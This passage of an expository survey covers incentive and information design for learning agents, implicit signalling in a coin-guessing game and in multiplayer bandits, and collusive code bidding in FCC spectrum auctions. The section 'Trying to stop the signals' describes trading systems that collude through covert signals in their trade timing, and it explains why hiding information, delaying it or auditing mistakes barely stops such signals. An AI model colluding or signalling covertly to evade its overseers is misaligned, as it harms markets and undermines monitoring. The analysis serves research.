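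The principal could do slightly better by threatening to pay nothing at the second stage if the first one fails. A first success would then be worth an extra 0.1 to the agent, so the principal could pay 0.9 for it instead of 1 and raise its own total to a little over 1.04. But an agent that works hard still fails a tenth of the time, and the principal would then have to refuse a contract that benefits both sides. Ivanov and colleagues exclude such threats by looking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each party's plan is best from every state onwards, including states reached only through bad luck. This seems sensible for learners, which make mistakes and try things at random.

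To find the equilibrium, the procedure alternates between the two parties:

1. Start with any policy for the principal, such as never paying.
2. Hold that policy fixed for all future states and find the agent's best response to every contract it could face now.
3. Hold the agent's responses fixed and find the principal's best contracts.
4. Repeat until the principal's policy stops changing.

If the game lasts $T$ steps, the procedure settles within $T+1$ rounds. The plans become correct for the final step first, then for one step earlier with each further round. In games without a last step, the procedure may fail to settle. It also needs an agent that anticipates future contracts, unlike the no-regret agent that keeps working after its pay has stopped.

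When the principal doesn't know the game, Q-learning can carry out both optimisations. The principal learns how much it would gain from each action the agent might take, and a linear program then finds the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer the action the principal has chosen. Ivanov and colleagues tested this on randomly generated projects with 1,023 states. Against an agent that responded perfectly, the learned contracts brought the principal's earnings to within about 2% of the optimum, even though they encouraged the right action in only about 90% of states.

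Small errors in payment can greatly reduce the principal's earnings, though. In the two-stage project, suppose the principal misjudges the agent's cost and pays 0.99 for a success instead of 1. The agent then prefers to slack, and the principal's earnings for that stage fall from 0.5 to 0.06. If the principal had paid 1.01, it would have earned 0.49. Ivanov and colleagues therefore propose nudging, which means adding a safety margin to the payments. The margin must be larger when the principal's estimates are worse or when outcomes reveal less about which action the agent took.

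### What cooperation costs in the Coin Game

With several agents, a contract may create the equilibrium the principal wants without removing an unwanted one. Ivanov and colleagues illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the lone cooperator gets nothing. If the principal pays each player 1 when both cooperate, cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but defection remains one. They therefore borrow the method of k-implementation and also promise 2 to a lone cooperator. The principal keeps paying for mutual cooperation because, unlike Baumann's planner, it can't use fines.

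The larger experiment uses the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps and pick up coins. An agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour, so their total reward is highest if each collects only its own colour. Selfish learners take both kinds. The principal recommends an action to each agent and pays it for complying, aiming to get the highest total reward while paying as little as possible.

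In training, the agents matched the total reward of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30% of that total. Paying each agent the other's reward would also align their interests, but the payments would equal 100% of the total reward. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch against the trained principal. The new agents followed its recommendations in 80% to 90% of states, and the total reward and the share paid out stayed close to their training levels. A fixed-share scheme with the same budget did much worse because it overpaid in some states and underpaid in others.

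On a 3 × 3 grid, about 30% again appeared to be enough in training, but the new agents fell short of full cooperation and found policies that earned them 5% to 10% more than following the advice. The likely cause is that the simulated agents used in training either followed all of the recommendations in an episode or ignored them all. This shortcut was used because checking the contracts against everything an opponent might do is impractical. Raising the payments by another 10% of the total reward solved the problem, so a budget based only on the training results would have been too low.

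### Letters that the reader may ignore

A principal that knows something the agent doesn't can influence the agent without paying it. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a professor who writes recommendation letters to a company. A third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, and can't tell them apart without the letters. The professor gains 1 from every hire.

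The company is in the same position as the judge whom a prosecutor persuades. If 100 of 300 students are strong, the company hires nobody without letters, while with honest letters the company and the professor each gain 100. If the professor also recommends 45% of the weak students, the company still gains 10 by hiring everyone with a letter, and the professor gains 190.

If a fraction $q$ of weak students get letters, the company gains $100 - 200q$ by following the letters, so it has a reason to follow them as long as $q$ is at most one half. Economists call this condition an obedience constraint. Like the judge, the company has to know the policy the professor has committed to.

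Two learners have no such shared knowledge at the start. Suppose the professor begins by recommending half of the students at random. The 150 letters then recommend 50 strong students and 100 weak ones. The company loses 50 by following them, so it learns to reject everyone. From then on the professor earns nothing whichever students it recommends, so it has no reason to make the letters more informative, and the company has no reason to start reading them.

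This happened in the experiments when the professor learned only from its own reward. It also happened when the professor used what Lin and colleagues call the signalling gradient, which takes account of how the company's policy responds to a letter. If $\omega$ denotes the parameters of the sender's signalling rule $\varphi$, this gradient is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[W(s,a)\,\big(\nabla_\omega \log \varphi(\sigma \mid s,o) + \nabla_\omega \log \pi(a \mid o,\sigma)\big)\Big],$$

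where $W(s,a)$ is the sender's long-run reward when the receiver takes action $a$ in state $s$, $\sigma$ is the signal, $o$ is what the receiver sees for itself and $\pi$ is its policy. The second term is the receiver's reaction. Unlike a payment, a signal can change behaviour within the same episode, so the sender doesn't have to wait for the receiver to learn from it.

The obedience constraint fixed the problem by penalizing the sender during training for using signals that the receiver would do better to ignore. With this penalty, the professor learned the profitable mixture of honest and false letters. A method designed for cooperating agents, in which the receiver's feedback trains the sender, led to honest letters instead.

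Lin and colleagues also stop the sender from issuing direct commands in longer games. If there is one signal for each action, the receiver can only obey or ignore the signal, and a few bad commands can destroy its trust. Signals that describe the state give the receiver more information to act on. In a grid game, the receiver looked for a green apple it couldn't see, while the sender saw everything and was rewarded only when the receiver reached a red one. Both the signalling gradient and the constraint mattered in this game. The sender's reward fell as the receiver saw more for itself.

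A company that looks ahead may ignore even useful letters to force the professor to be honest. It gains 10 from each batch of 300 students under the professor's favourite policy and would gain 100 under honest letters. If it multiplies gains by 0.9 for each batch of delay, it would be willing to reject up to 21 batches in a row. Lin and colleagues suggest that the professor leave the company a larger margin, and in their tests a stricter constraint produced more honest letters. Receivers may also have other sources of information. In *Informational Design of Dynamic Multi-Agent System*, Zhang and Zhu (2021) let each agent choose which signal to consult before it acts, so the principal must make the agent prefer its signal.

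### Training partners and real agents

All of these principals learn with access to the agents' internals. Baumann's planner and Yang's incentive function use the learners' parameters and gradients, Ivanov's contracts use the agents' estimates of future reward, and Lin's sender differentiates through the receiver's policy. A firm that trains its own pricing agent would be unlikely to share this information with a marketplace.

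Baumann and colleagues proposed estimating a learner's parameters from its actions but did not test this. Yang and colleagues suggested training a copy to imitate each agent. A good copy shows what the agent does now, but the planner also needs to know how the agent will change when its rewards change, because two agents that behave identically now can learn at very different speeds.

Another solution is to train the principal on simulated agents and then let it deal with real ones. The best evidence for this comes from the new agents in the Coin Game, although they were also Q-learners in the same simulated world. Lin and colleagues argue that a trained sender should be able to persuade any rational, self-interested receiver, but their own results suggest a difficulty. The professor used the signal 1 for strong students in some runs and 0 in others, and the company it trained with learned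 the right meaning each time. A company from a different run might take every letter to mean the opposite until it learned the new code.

*Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026) studies a principal that has to learn how to influence an agent while the agent is also learning. The two repeat a Markov decision process of fixed length, and at each step the principal offers a payment for each action. The principal first estimates which payments get the agent to take which actions, then uses those payments to guide the agent towards the highest combined reward. If the agent keeps its regret low and explores enough, the total shortfall from the highest possible combined reward grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode goes to zero.

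Suppose an insurer's customer gains 0.6 from driving carelessly and 0.4 from driving carefully, while the insurer gains 0.1 and 0.7 respectively. Careful driving gives the two a higher combined gain, 1.1 rather than 0.7, and the customer will choose it if the insurer offers a discount above 0.2 for it. The insurer has to discover this threshold. If careful driving this year also leads to better offers next year, a smaller discount may be enough, so the insurer can't measure each year in isolation.

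Helou's conditions on the agent are restrictive, but a principal needs some condition of this kind. Helou cites earlier results in which a principal that can assume nothing about the agent's responses has regret that grows in proportion to time. A customer who turns down discounts to get larger ones, like the website user who refused small bonuses, could violate the low-regret condition.

### Guiding a single agent

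A principal may not need to influence every agent. In *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) guide one agent in a team and let the others adapt to it. The agents share a reward and have several equally good equilibria, one of which the principal prefers. The principal gives the chosen agent an extra goal compatible with the team's, and a small network that turns this goal into an additional input for the agent's decisions.

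One test was Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on hints. Good players use conventions about what a hint means, but a team can get stuck with a poor convention. Liu and colleagues rewarded one agent for following a convention that human players use. The team adopted it and scored better. Giving every agent the same guidance worked about as well for the main task but established the convention less reliably, perhaps because it is hard to give several agents extra goals that don't conflict.

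The method requires the principal to know which agents' decisions depend on which others, and Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation. The shared reward matters even more, because self-interested players will follow a guided agent only if doing so increases their own reward. In the stag hunt with a safe payoff of 0.5 for hare, a principal could pay one player to keep hunting stag. The other would then earn 1 by joining in, and the payments could stop once it had learned to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, if the principal paid one player to cooperate, the other would still earn more by defecting.

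## Players who can signal only by acting: a guessing game and colliding bandit players

Unlike the professor who writes recommendation letters, players who rely on implicit signalling have no channel made for sending information. They signal through their actions, and an action that carries a message often serves its ordinary purpose less well. In two simple models, we can calculate how much players gain and lose by signalling this way.

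### A guessing game

*Online Matching Pennies* (Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman, 2003) analyses a game in which one player knows the future and the other doesn't. In the version in *Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014), Alice and Bob guess the tosses of a fair coin one at a time, and they score a point only when both are right. Alice learns the whole sequence of tosses just before the game starts, while Bob sees each toss and Alice's guess only after each round. They can agree on a plan before Alice learns the sequence, but they can't talk afterwards.

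If Alice could send free messages, she would tell Bob the sequence and they would score in every round. If she guesses right each time, Bob learns nothing about later tosses, so they score half the time. To do better, Alice has to guess wrong on purpose in some rounds. For example, she can use her guess in each odd round to tell Bob the next toss, which he then copies. They score in every even round and, by luck, in a quarter of the odd ones, for an average of 5/8.

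Finch describes a better plan that uses blocks of three rounds. During each block, Alice signals which side will come up more often in the next one, and Bob then guesses that side in all three rounds. Suppose the tosses are heads, tails, heads. Bob guesses heads three times, so they can't score in the second round whatever Alice does, and she uses her guess in that round to name the more common side in the next block. If all three tosses match, they could score in every round, so she signals in the third and loses the point half the time. Three quarters of blocks contain both heads and tails and earn 2 points, while the rest earn 2.5 on average. Overall, they score in 17/24 of the rounds, or about 0.71.

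### The entropy limit

The best possible plan scores about 0.81. The proof uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47. Let $X$ be the toss, $A$ Alice's guess and $B$ Bob's guess in a typical round. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, write the limit as

$$H(A \mid X, B) \;\ge\; I(X;B).$$

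The left-hand side is how uncertain someone who knows the toss and Bob's guess would still be about Alice's guess. The right-hand side is how much information Bob's guesses contain about the toss. Alice can tell Bob about later tosses only by varying her guess in ways that the current toss and Bob's guess don't determine, and Bob can't use more information than this variation carries. If Alice is always right, the left-hand side is zero and Bob does no better than chance.

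Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez (2006), in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources*, study signalling costs in more general games. Their main result, as summarized by Wittur (2018) in *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, is that every long-run pattern of play satisfies a constraint of this kind, and that the players can achieve every pattern that satisfies it. Wittur also credits them with the first model in which sending information can be costly. Earlier models, such as Crawford and Sobel's, assumed cheap talk.

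The figure of 0.81 follows in a few steps. Alice's guesses depend only on the tosses and the agreed plan, so over $n$ rounds the tosses and her guesses together contain $n$ bits. The uncertainty about each new round, given all earlier rounds, therefore averages exactly 1 bit. Bob bases his guess only on those earlier rounds, so someone who knows only his guess is at least as uncertain about the new round.

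Once we know Bob's guess, the toss and Alice's guess can combine in four ways, and only one of them scores. If a share $x$ of rounds score, the uncertainty is greatest when the three losing combinations are equally common. The players can therefore achieve $x$ only if

$$H(x) + (1-x)\log_2 3 \;\ge\; 1,$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $x$. For $x$ above 1/4 the left-hand side falls as $x$ rises, and it reaches 1 at $x \approx 0.8107$. The same equation appears in García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González's *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information*, which one of the game's inventors co-wrote. Cuff and Zhao print the optimum as 0.82, but at that value the left-hand side is only about 0.965.

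At the optimum, each losing combination occurs in about 6.3% of rounds. Alice is wrong 12.6% of the time, but half of her errors don't change the result because Bob is wrong in those rounds too. She conveys 0.45 bits per round through her guesses, which is enough for Bob to be right 87% of the time.

To get close to this score, the players need very long blocks. With blocks of 1,000 rounds, they would agree in advance on a list of roughly $2^{453}$ sequences of guesses for Bob. Alice finds a sequence that matches about 874 of the next 1,000 tosses and uses the pattern of her guesses in the current block to tell Bob which one it is. Nobody could write down such a list, so practical plans won't reach the 0.81 limit this way.

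### Trying to stop the signals

Cuff and Zhao imagine two stock-trading systems that collude to move prices and communicate through the timing of their trades. A principal might try to prevent this by hiding information, delaying it or looking for suspicious mistakes. Some of these measures achieve very little in the guessing game.

Cuff and Zhao prove that the limit on the average score is the same if Bob sees only Alice's guesses and not the tosses. The players then need a different plan, because in Finch's plan Bob uses the tosses to work out which guess was the message. A fixed delay before Bob sees Alice's guesses doesn't lower the long-run limit either, because Alice can send her information earlier by the same amount. The score falls to one half if Bob never sees her guesses, or if Alice learns each toss only just before she guesses it. In the second case she has nothing useful to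 tell him, because past tosses don't help predict later ones.

Auditing Alice's mistakes helps less than one might expect. If an auditor lets her be wrong in at most 5% of rounds, the entropy constraint still allows an average score of 0.77, and a 1% limit allows 0.66. A rare mistake carries a lot of information because it could have happened in any of many rounds.

But people fall far short of the limit. García-Gallego and her co-authors had pairs of students play 55 rounds at a time. The optimum is about 45 points, and Finch's plan would earn about 39. Pairs who couldn't talk averaged 26.2, slightly below the 27.5 they could expect if Alice was always right and Bob always chose the same side. Pairs who could chat for three minutes first averaged 31.9. In one session with chat, only two of 30 pairs agreed to use a deliberate mistake to signal the next tosses.

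García-Gallego and colleagues conclude that signalling also arose without chat, because the pairs that appeared to use it had the highest scores. This evidence seems weak, because five such pairs averaged 31.6 in the first game, and always choosing the more common side would have earned 32. The effect of the chat is clearer. The players chatted before either had seen the tosses, so they could only agree on a code, and a principal who monitored messages during play would have found nothing.

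### Collisions as messages

Unlike Alice, who starts with all the information, the players in a multi-player bandit problem have to gather it themselves. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. In the multi-player version, several learners choose at once, and those that choose the same option collide and earn nothing in that round. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (Lugosi and Mehrabian, 2018) gives the example of radio devices that share channels when the licensed users are idle.

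Suppose two devices share three channels, on which a lone transmission succeeds 80%, 60% and 40% of the time. The best assignment puts one device on each of the two best channels, for an average of 1.4 successes per round. Regret in this problem is the difference between the group's total under that assignment and its actual total.

The devices have no separate way to exchange what they learn, but they can collide on purpose. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, describe how their 2019 algorithm uses this:

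1. The players try channels at random until they are all on different ones. From their collisions they also work out how many players there are, and each gets a rank that fixes when it sends and receives.
2. They explore the channels while avoiding each other, and each records its own success rates.
3. At agreed times, they exchange these rates in binary. To send a 1, the sender moves to the receiver's channel and causes a collision. To send a 0, it stays away.
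4. They pool their data, keep the channels that are clearly good enough and drop those that clearly aren't.
5. They repeat this with longer and longer periods of exploration until they have found a good channel for everyone.

If one player's estimate for a channel is 0.625, or 0.101 in binary, it sends the estimate by colliding, staying away and colliding again. If the other player's estimate is 0.5 from the same number of trials, it averages the two to get 0.5625, based on twice as much data. Both players lose whatever they would have earned in a round when they collide, so two collisions on the better channels mean a combined loss of 2.8 successes on average.

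This is a good investment in a long game. Even a central controller that assigns $M$ players to channels has to test the poor channels, which over $T$ rounds costs it about

$$\ln T \sum_{k>M} \frac{\mu_M - \mu_k}{D_k},$$

where $\mu_k$ is the average reward of the $k$-th best channel and $D_k$ measures how easily one can tell that channel from the $M$-th best by sampling. In the example, $D_3$ is about 0.081. Over a million rounds, the controller has to test the worst channel about 170 times and loses 0.2 each time, for a total of 34.

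Researchers first thought that players without a controller would lose $M$ times as much, because each would have to test the poor channels for itself. Boursier and Perchet explain that this is true only if the players ignore the information they can get from collisions. An algorithm by Wang and colleagues (2020) matches the loss with a controller by having one player do all the testing and use collisions to inform the others whenever its list of the best channels changes. In the example, the two players lose about 34 instead of 68. With ten players, the loss would be a tenth of what it would be if each player tested separately. These figures leave out set-up costs and other losses that grow more slowly than $\ln T$.

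Messages matter even more when a channel's quality differs between players. Suppose two players share channels A and B. A is worth 0.9 to both, but B is worth 0.8 to player 1 and 0.1 to player 2. Both prefer A, so they can't tell from their rankings alone who should take B. If they exchange the numbers, they can see that player 1 should take it, for a total of 1.7 instead of the 1.0 they would get if player 2 did.

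Boursier and Perchet nevertheless consider most of these algorithms unrealistic. The reward that players lose by communicating grows slowly with time, but it can be large when there are many players and channels or when the channels are hard to tell apart. Real networks allow very little communication of this kind.

### When the players are selfish

These algorithms are designed for players who all want the highest total reward. A selfish player could lie about its data. In the last example, player 1 could report that B is worth nothing to it. The reported total would then be highest with player 1 on A, so player 1 would earn 0.9 instead of 0.8, while player 2's reward would fall from 0.9 to 0.1. A selfish player could also stay on the best channel despite collisions, which raises its reward if the others leave after a few of them.

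Boursier and Perchet's 2020 algorithms make cooperation an approximate equilibrium. If collisions are visible, the players follow a common plan that includes messages and enforce it with grim trigger, a threat to punish any deviation permanently, as in the folk theorem. The punishment harms every player, including those who followed the plan.

In the three-channel example, such a punishment can cut a player's earnings almost in half. If the two players take turns on the better channels, each earns 0.7 per round. If one player instead chooses among the three channels at random, with probabilities of about 54%, 38% and 8%, the other earns only 0.37 per round whichever channel it picks. The punisher also earns less than 0.7, so both players have a reason to keep taking turns.

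The equilibrium is approximate because a player may still gain a little by cheating, but the total gain grows at most like $\ln T$. If the limit were $50\ln T$, for instance, a player could gain at most about 690 by cheating over a million rounds, compared with the 700,000 it would earn by cooperating.

Endless punishment is risky in practice. Most of these algorithms assume all players start and stop together, but real devices join and leave at different times. A new device that transmitted on an occupied channel could look like a cheater, and a single false alarm would end cooperation permanently.

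When players value the channels differently, strategic behaviour may prevent them from reaching the best assignment. Boursier and Perchet aim instead for the average result of random serial dictatorship, in which players choose channels in turn, in a random order. In the example with channels A and B, whoever chooses first takes A. The total value is 1.7 if player 2 goes first and 1.0 if player 1 does, for an average of 1.35. Neither player can gain by misstating its values, because each takes the best channel left.

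### What the players see

Sometimes a player sees only its own reward, so it cannot tell from one failed transmission whether the cause was a collision or a poor channel. This ambiguity slows down messages but doesn't prevent them, because the sender can repeat each collision until bad luck becomes an unlikely explanation. On the channel that works 60% of the time, about 15 collisions in a row reduce the chance of a misreading to one in a million, while a channel that works 1% of the time requires nearly 1,400.

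| What each player sees | Rounds needed to send one bit |
|---|---|
| Its reward and whether it collided | 1 |
| Only its reward | About $\ln(T)/\mu$ on a channel with average reward $\mu$ |
| Only the channel's quality, whether or not it collided | No number is enough |

The feedback rule therefore determines whether players can send messages and how fast. It also affects punishment, because a player that sees only a few failures can't distinguish a cheat from bad luck. When the players have no collision information, Boursier and Perchet's solution uses no messages, so there are no reports to falsify. The hard part is then to assign ranks and count the players in a way that a selfish player can't manipulate.

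A principal can't always remove the feedback without doing other harm. In a test in the French city of Rennes, a device used acknowledgements from a server to learn which of three radio channels to transmit on. After 129 transmissions, its transmission rate was twice that of devices that chose at random. It couldn't have learned this without the acknowledgements. In any game where one player's action affects another's reward, a learner that sees its own rewards also gets some information about what the others did.

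### What players achieve without messages

Players who can't communicate still do fairly well if they have agreed on ranks beforehand. Each can aim for the channel that matches its rank, or they can rotate among the best channels in a fixed order. Boursier and Perchet's 2020 algorithm reduces the loss to $M$ times the controller's in the long run, and no algorithm that ignores collisions can do better. It performs badly when two channels are almost equally good, because players who rank them differently keep colliding. If the gap shrinks by a factor of ten, settling the ranking takes about a hundred times as many rounds.

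Bubeck and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem with a map, agreed in advance, from estimates to channels. They design the map so that players with similar estimates always choose different channels, even if someone sometimes has to take a slightly worse one. With high probability the players never collide, and their regret grows at most like $\sqrt{T\log T}$, however close the channels are in quality. But the bound also grows like $K^{11/2}$, where $K$ is the number of channels, so doubling $K$ multiplies it by about 45.

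Lugosi and Mehrabian's players need no ranks and see only their own rewards, though they must know how many players there are. Each starts by choosing channels at random and corrects its estimates for the collisions it can't see. With two players and three channels, a player has its channel to itself two thirds of the time, so an average reward of 0.4 means that the channel would give 0.6 without collisions. A player that has identified the best channels keeps choosing at random for 24 times as long as it has already spent, because the other players' estimates would be wrong if it stopped too soon. It then tries the best channels at random and stays for good on the first one that gives it a reward. Any other player that tries that channel gets nothing and keeps trying the best channels.

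For $m$ players, the regret is of order $mK\log(T)/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the worst channel worth using and the best one not worth using. Some coordination of this kind is necessary, because when each player runs a standard single-player algorithm, the results are good on average but the losses in some runs grow linearly with time.

Lugosi and Mehrabian use similar methods for games in which the players value the channels differently. With high probability, their players quickly reach an assignment in which nobody could gain more than a small amount by switching channels. This assignment may not be the best for the group. In the example with channels A and B, player 1 may end up on A and player 2 on B, for a total reward of 1.0 instead of 1.7, and neither can do better by switching alone.

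## Spectrum auctions in which bidders signalled through their bids

Companies bidding for American radio licences in the 1990s could send messages at almost no cost, whereas players in the guessing game and the bandit problem give up some of their reward to do so. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which started auctioning the licences in 1994, published every bid, and a company could put a message in the last three digits of its bid.

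### Why the FCC published every bid

The FCC sold hundreds of licences at once, each for one block of frequencies in one area, in what economists call a simultaneous ascending auction. In every round, companies could raise the bid on any licence they were eligible to buy, and the FCC then announced all the new bids and who had made them. The highest bidder on a licence held it provisionally. Bidding stayed open on all the licences until a round passed without a new bid.

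The FCC gave its reasons in *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1994). Nobody knew what a licence for a new kind of mobile phone service would earn, so the winner was likely to be the company that had overestimated it most. Companies that fear this "winner's curse" bid cautiously. If they see that others also value a licence highly, they can bid with more confidence, which tends to raise revenue. Keeping all the licences open to bids also helps companies that want several neighbouring ones, because they can switch to a back-up plan when one gets too expensive.

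The FCC saw that open rounds could help companies enforce a secret deal, because they can retaliate at once against a company that breaks it. In a sealed-bid auction, they would have to wait until the next auction. Writing for a federal appeals court in *High Plains Wireless, L.P. v. Federal Communications Commission*, Ginsburg (2002) observed that the agency had worried only about deals made outside the bidding and had not expected bidders to collude through the bids themselves.

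### Naming a market in the last three digits

The DEF auction ran from August 1996 to January 1997. It offered 1,479 licences, one each for the D, E and F frequency blocks in 493 markets. The FCC had numbered the markets from 1 to 493, and companies entered bids to the dollar, so the last three digits of a bid could identify a market. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, call this practice code bidding.

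In one of their examples, US West and McLeod both wanted the D licence in Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). The table gives the bids in dollars.

| Round | Rochester | Waterloo | Marshalltown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | | McLeod 287,000 | McLeod 56,000 |
| 46 | US West 568,000 | | |
| 52 | McLeod 689,000 | | |
| 55 | US West 723,000 | | |
| 58 | McLeod 795,000 | | |
| 59 | US West 875,000 | US West 313,378 | |
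| 60 | | McLeod 345,000 | |
| 62 | McLeod 963,000 | | |
| 64 | US West 1,059,000 | | US West 62,378 |
| 65 | | | McLeod 69,000 |
| 68 | | AT&T 371,000 | |

Until round 58, the two companies outbid each other in Rochester. In round 59, US West also bid in Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the high bidder since round 24, and used Rochester's market number as the last digits of its bid. McLeod took Waterloo back for $58,000 more than its earlier bid, but bid again in Rochester. US West then did the same in Marshalltown. McLeod raised its bid there by $13,000 to get the licence back and stopped bidding in Rochester, which US West won for $1,059,000. During the same dispute, US West outbid McLeod in three other Iowa markets.

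Choosing the last three digits of a bid costs at most $999. The larger risk for US West was that McLeod would not bid back, leaving US West with a licence in Waterloo for $313,378. Bidders could reduce this risk by withdrawing a coded bid once the rival had seen it.

A bidder can make a clear threat without putting a code in its bid. NorthCoast and NextWave were competing for a licence in Canton, Ohio, where NextWave bid $861,000 in round 160. NorthCoast responded by bidding $1,339,011 in Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, where it had not bid for over a hundred rounds and NextWave had the high bid of $1,217,000. Cramton and Schwartz call this a retaliating bid. NextWave took Harrisburg back for $1,473,000 and let NorthCoast have Canton for $947,011. NorthCoast ended many of its bids in 011, so those digits were not a code.

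### How many companies signalled, and what they paid

Cramton and Schwartz used a computer program to search the auction's 23,157 bids. The program picked out a bid as possible retaliation if it met three conditions:

- The bidder had not bid in that market during the previous ten rounds.
- The company it outbid had outbid it for some other licence in the previous two rounds.
- The bidder had bid on the contested licence within two rounds of the possible retaliation.

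The program found 559 candidates from round 40 onwards. After checking these by hand and searching the whole auction for codes, Cramton and Schwartz kept 37 episodes, some of which involved several rounds and markets. The sender won the licence it wanted within five rounds in 12 of the 23 episodes with codes and 7 of the 14 without, so codes don't seem to have made much difference to the success rate. The total is probably too low, because they left out early retaliation without codes, as well as single uncoded bids that worked so quickly they might have been coincidences.

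Six of the 153 registered bidders started 32 of the 37 episodes, and no other bidder started more than one. The six included AT&T, which used a code early on and later retaliated without one. Together they won 476 licences, or about 40% of the spectrum on offer, measured by the population it covered. The table compares what they paid per person covered with what other bidders paid.

| | Six signalling bidders | Other bidders |
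|---|---|---|
| D and E blocks | $2.52 | $4.34 |
| D and E blocks, adjusted | $3.06 | $4.41 |
| F block | $1.67 | $1.65 |
| F block, adjusted | $1.23 | $1.47 |

The adjusted figures account for differences between markets, such as population, income and the number of early bidders. For the D and E blocks, they also account for Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices. After adjustment, the six signalling bidders paid 31% less than the others on the D and E blocks and 16% less on the F block, which the FCC had reserved for smaller companies. The evidence for the F-block difference is weaker.

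### What the prices can't show about cause

The licences that companies won by signalling were not especially cheap. Cramton and Schwartz used prices in other markets to predict what each would have cost without signalling. By their two estimates, the government lost $12.3 million or $17.5 million on these licences, in an auction that raised over $2 billion. More than half of the loss came from a single licence in Seattle. Retaliation also raised prices by about $5.5 million in total in the markets where it took place.

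However, companies signalled mainly where a rival was already driving up the price. In markets where the threat of retaliation kept rivals away, there was no signal to detect and the price may have stayed low. Cramton and Schwartz compare this to price wars, which can keep a cartel together even though they lower prices while they last. They therefore give more weight to the comparison between bidders and think the indirect losses may be large.

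That seems plausible, but the six bidders may have paid less for other reasons, such as being more patient or better at finding undervalued licences. A company that hunts for bargains might also be quick to retaliate when a rival threatens one. Cramton and Schwartz can adjust for differences between markets but not between companies, and they describe their evidence of signalling as circumstantial.

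The evidence is more direct for two licences. In *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998), the Department of Justice alleged that coded bids had led NextWave to give up Toledo and a company called High Plains to give up Lubbock, although each had been willing to pay more. The defendants settled, so no court tested these claims.

### Why bidders can divide the licences at low prices

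Cramton and Schwartz begin with an example in which nobody needs to signal. Two bidders compete for two identical items. Each bidder has a private value for an item, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and values a second item just as much. The price rises from zero until the bidders together want no more than two items.

Suppose one bidder values each item at 80. If both bidders settle for one item immediately, it gets one for nothing and gains 80. If it instead tries to win both while the rival keeps bidding for one, it succeeds only if the rival's value $x$ is below 80, and it then pays $x$ for each item. A bidder with value $v$ therefore expects to gain

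$$\int_0^v \frac{2(v-x)}{100}\,dx = \frac{v^2}{100},$$

which is 64 when $v$ is 80. Settling for one item is better for any value below 100, so both bidders do this and the seller gets nothing. If the bids are sealed, competing for both items is also an equilibrium. With open bidding and some standard assumptions about beliefs, only the low-price equilibrium remains.

Real licences differ, so the bidders must also work out who should get which. Kwasnica and Sherstyuk (2001), in *Collusion via Signaling in Multiple Object Auctions with Complementarities*, describe a theory by Brusco and Lopomo in which the opening bids settle this. Each of two bidders starts by bidding on the item it prefers. If they choose different items, both stop bidding. If either later bids on the other's item, they go back to competing for both items.

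In one of Kwasnica and Sherstyuk's examples, bidder 1 values items A and B at 96 and 72, and bidder 2 values them at 6 and 54. If they compete, bidder 1 wins A for 6 and B for 54. If they collude, bidder 1 gets A for 1 and bidder 2 gets B for 1, so the seller's revenue falls from 60 to 2. Bidder 1 gains 95 from this split, less than the 108 it would have gained by competing. It accepts the split because it knows only that bidder 2 prefers B, not bidder 2's actual values. If all values from 0 to 100 were equally likely beforehand, bidder 1 would expect to gain only about 75 by competing.

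When both bidders prefer the same item, they have to find out who will give way. Suppose bidder 1 values A at 38 and B at 8, while bidder 2 values A at 36 and B at 29. Both bid on A until its price reaches 8. Bidder 2 would then have to bid 9 for A, for a gain of at most 27, but it can gain 28 by buying B for 1. It switches to B, and the bidding ends. The seller gets 9 instead of the 44 it would get if they competed for both items.

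A third bidder makes such a division much harder, because a bidder who would get nothing has no reason to stop bidding. In the example with a revenue of 2, suppose a third bidder values A at 50 and B at 40. The other two can't divide the items until the prices reach those levels, so the seller gets at least 90, compared with 104 under full competition. Having more items makes a division easier, because more bidders can get something and each has more places to retaliate. US West could punish McLeod in five markets because McLeod was the high bidder in all of them.

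Kwasnica and Sherstyuk tested the theory in laboratory groups of two or five people. Each group took part in up to 25 auctions of two items and could communicate only through bids. Pairs often colluded, especially if they had experience with the same kind of auction, but groups of five never did. Because the groups stayed together, a player could also punish a rival in a later auction, so the results don't show that retaliation within a single auction is enough to sustain collusion. When owning both items was worth extra, players used strategies that work only in repeated auctions. For example, they could take turns buying both items at the minimum price.

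These strategies require the bidders to understand each other. There is no obvious way to divide over a thousand licences among companies of very different sizes. Cramton and Schwartz think bidders used signals to agree on a division.

### A penalty that the FCC withdrew

High Plains and Mercury both wanted the F licence in Lubbock, Texas (market 264), and High Plains was also the high bidder in Amarillo (market 13). Mercury bid $1,375,013 in Lubbock, a figure ending in Amarillo's market number. When High Plains bid again in Lubbock, Mercury bid $1,615,264 in Amarillo, a figure ending in Lubbock's market number. High Plains eventually gave up Lubbock, but it also complained to the FCC in November 1996, while the auction was still running.

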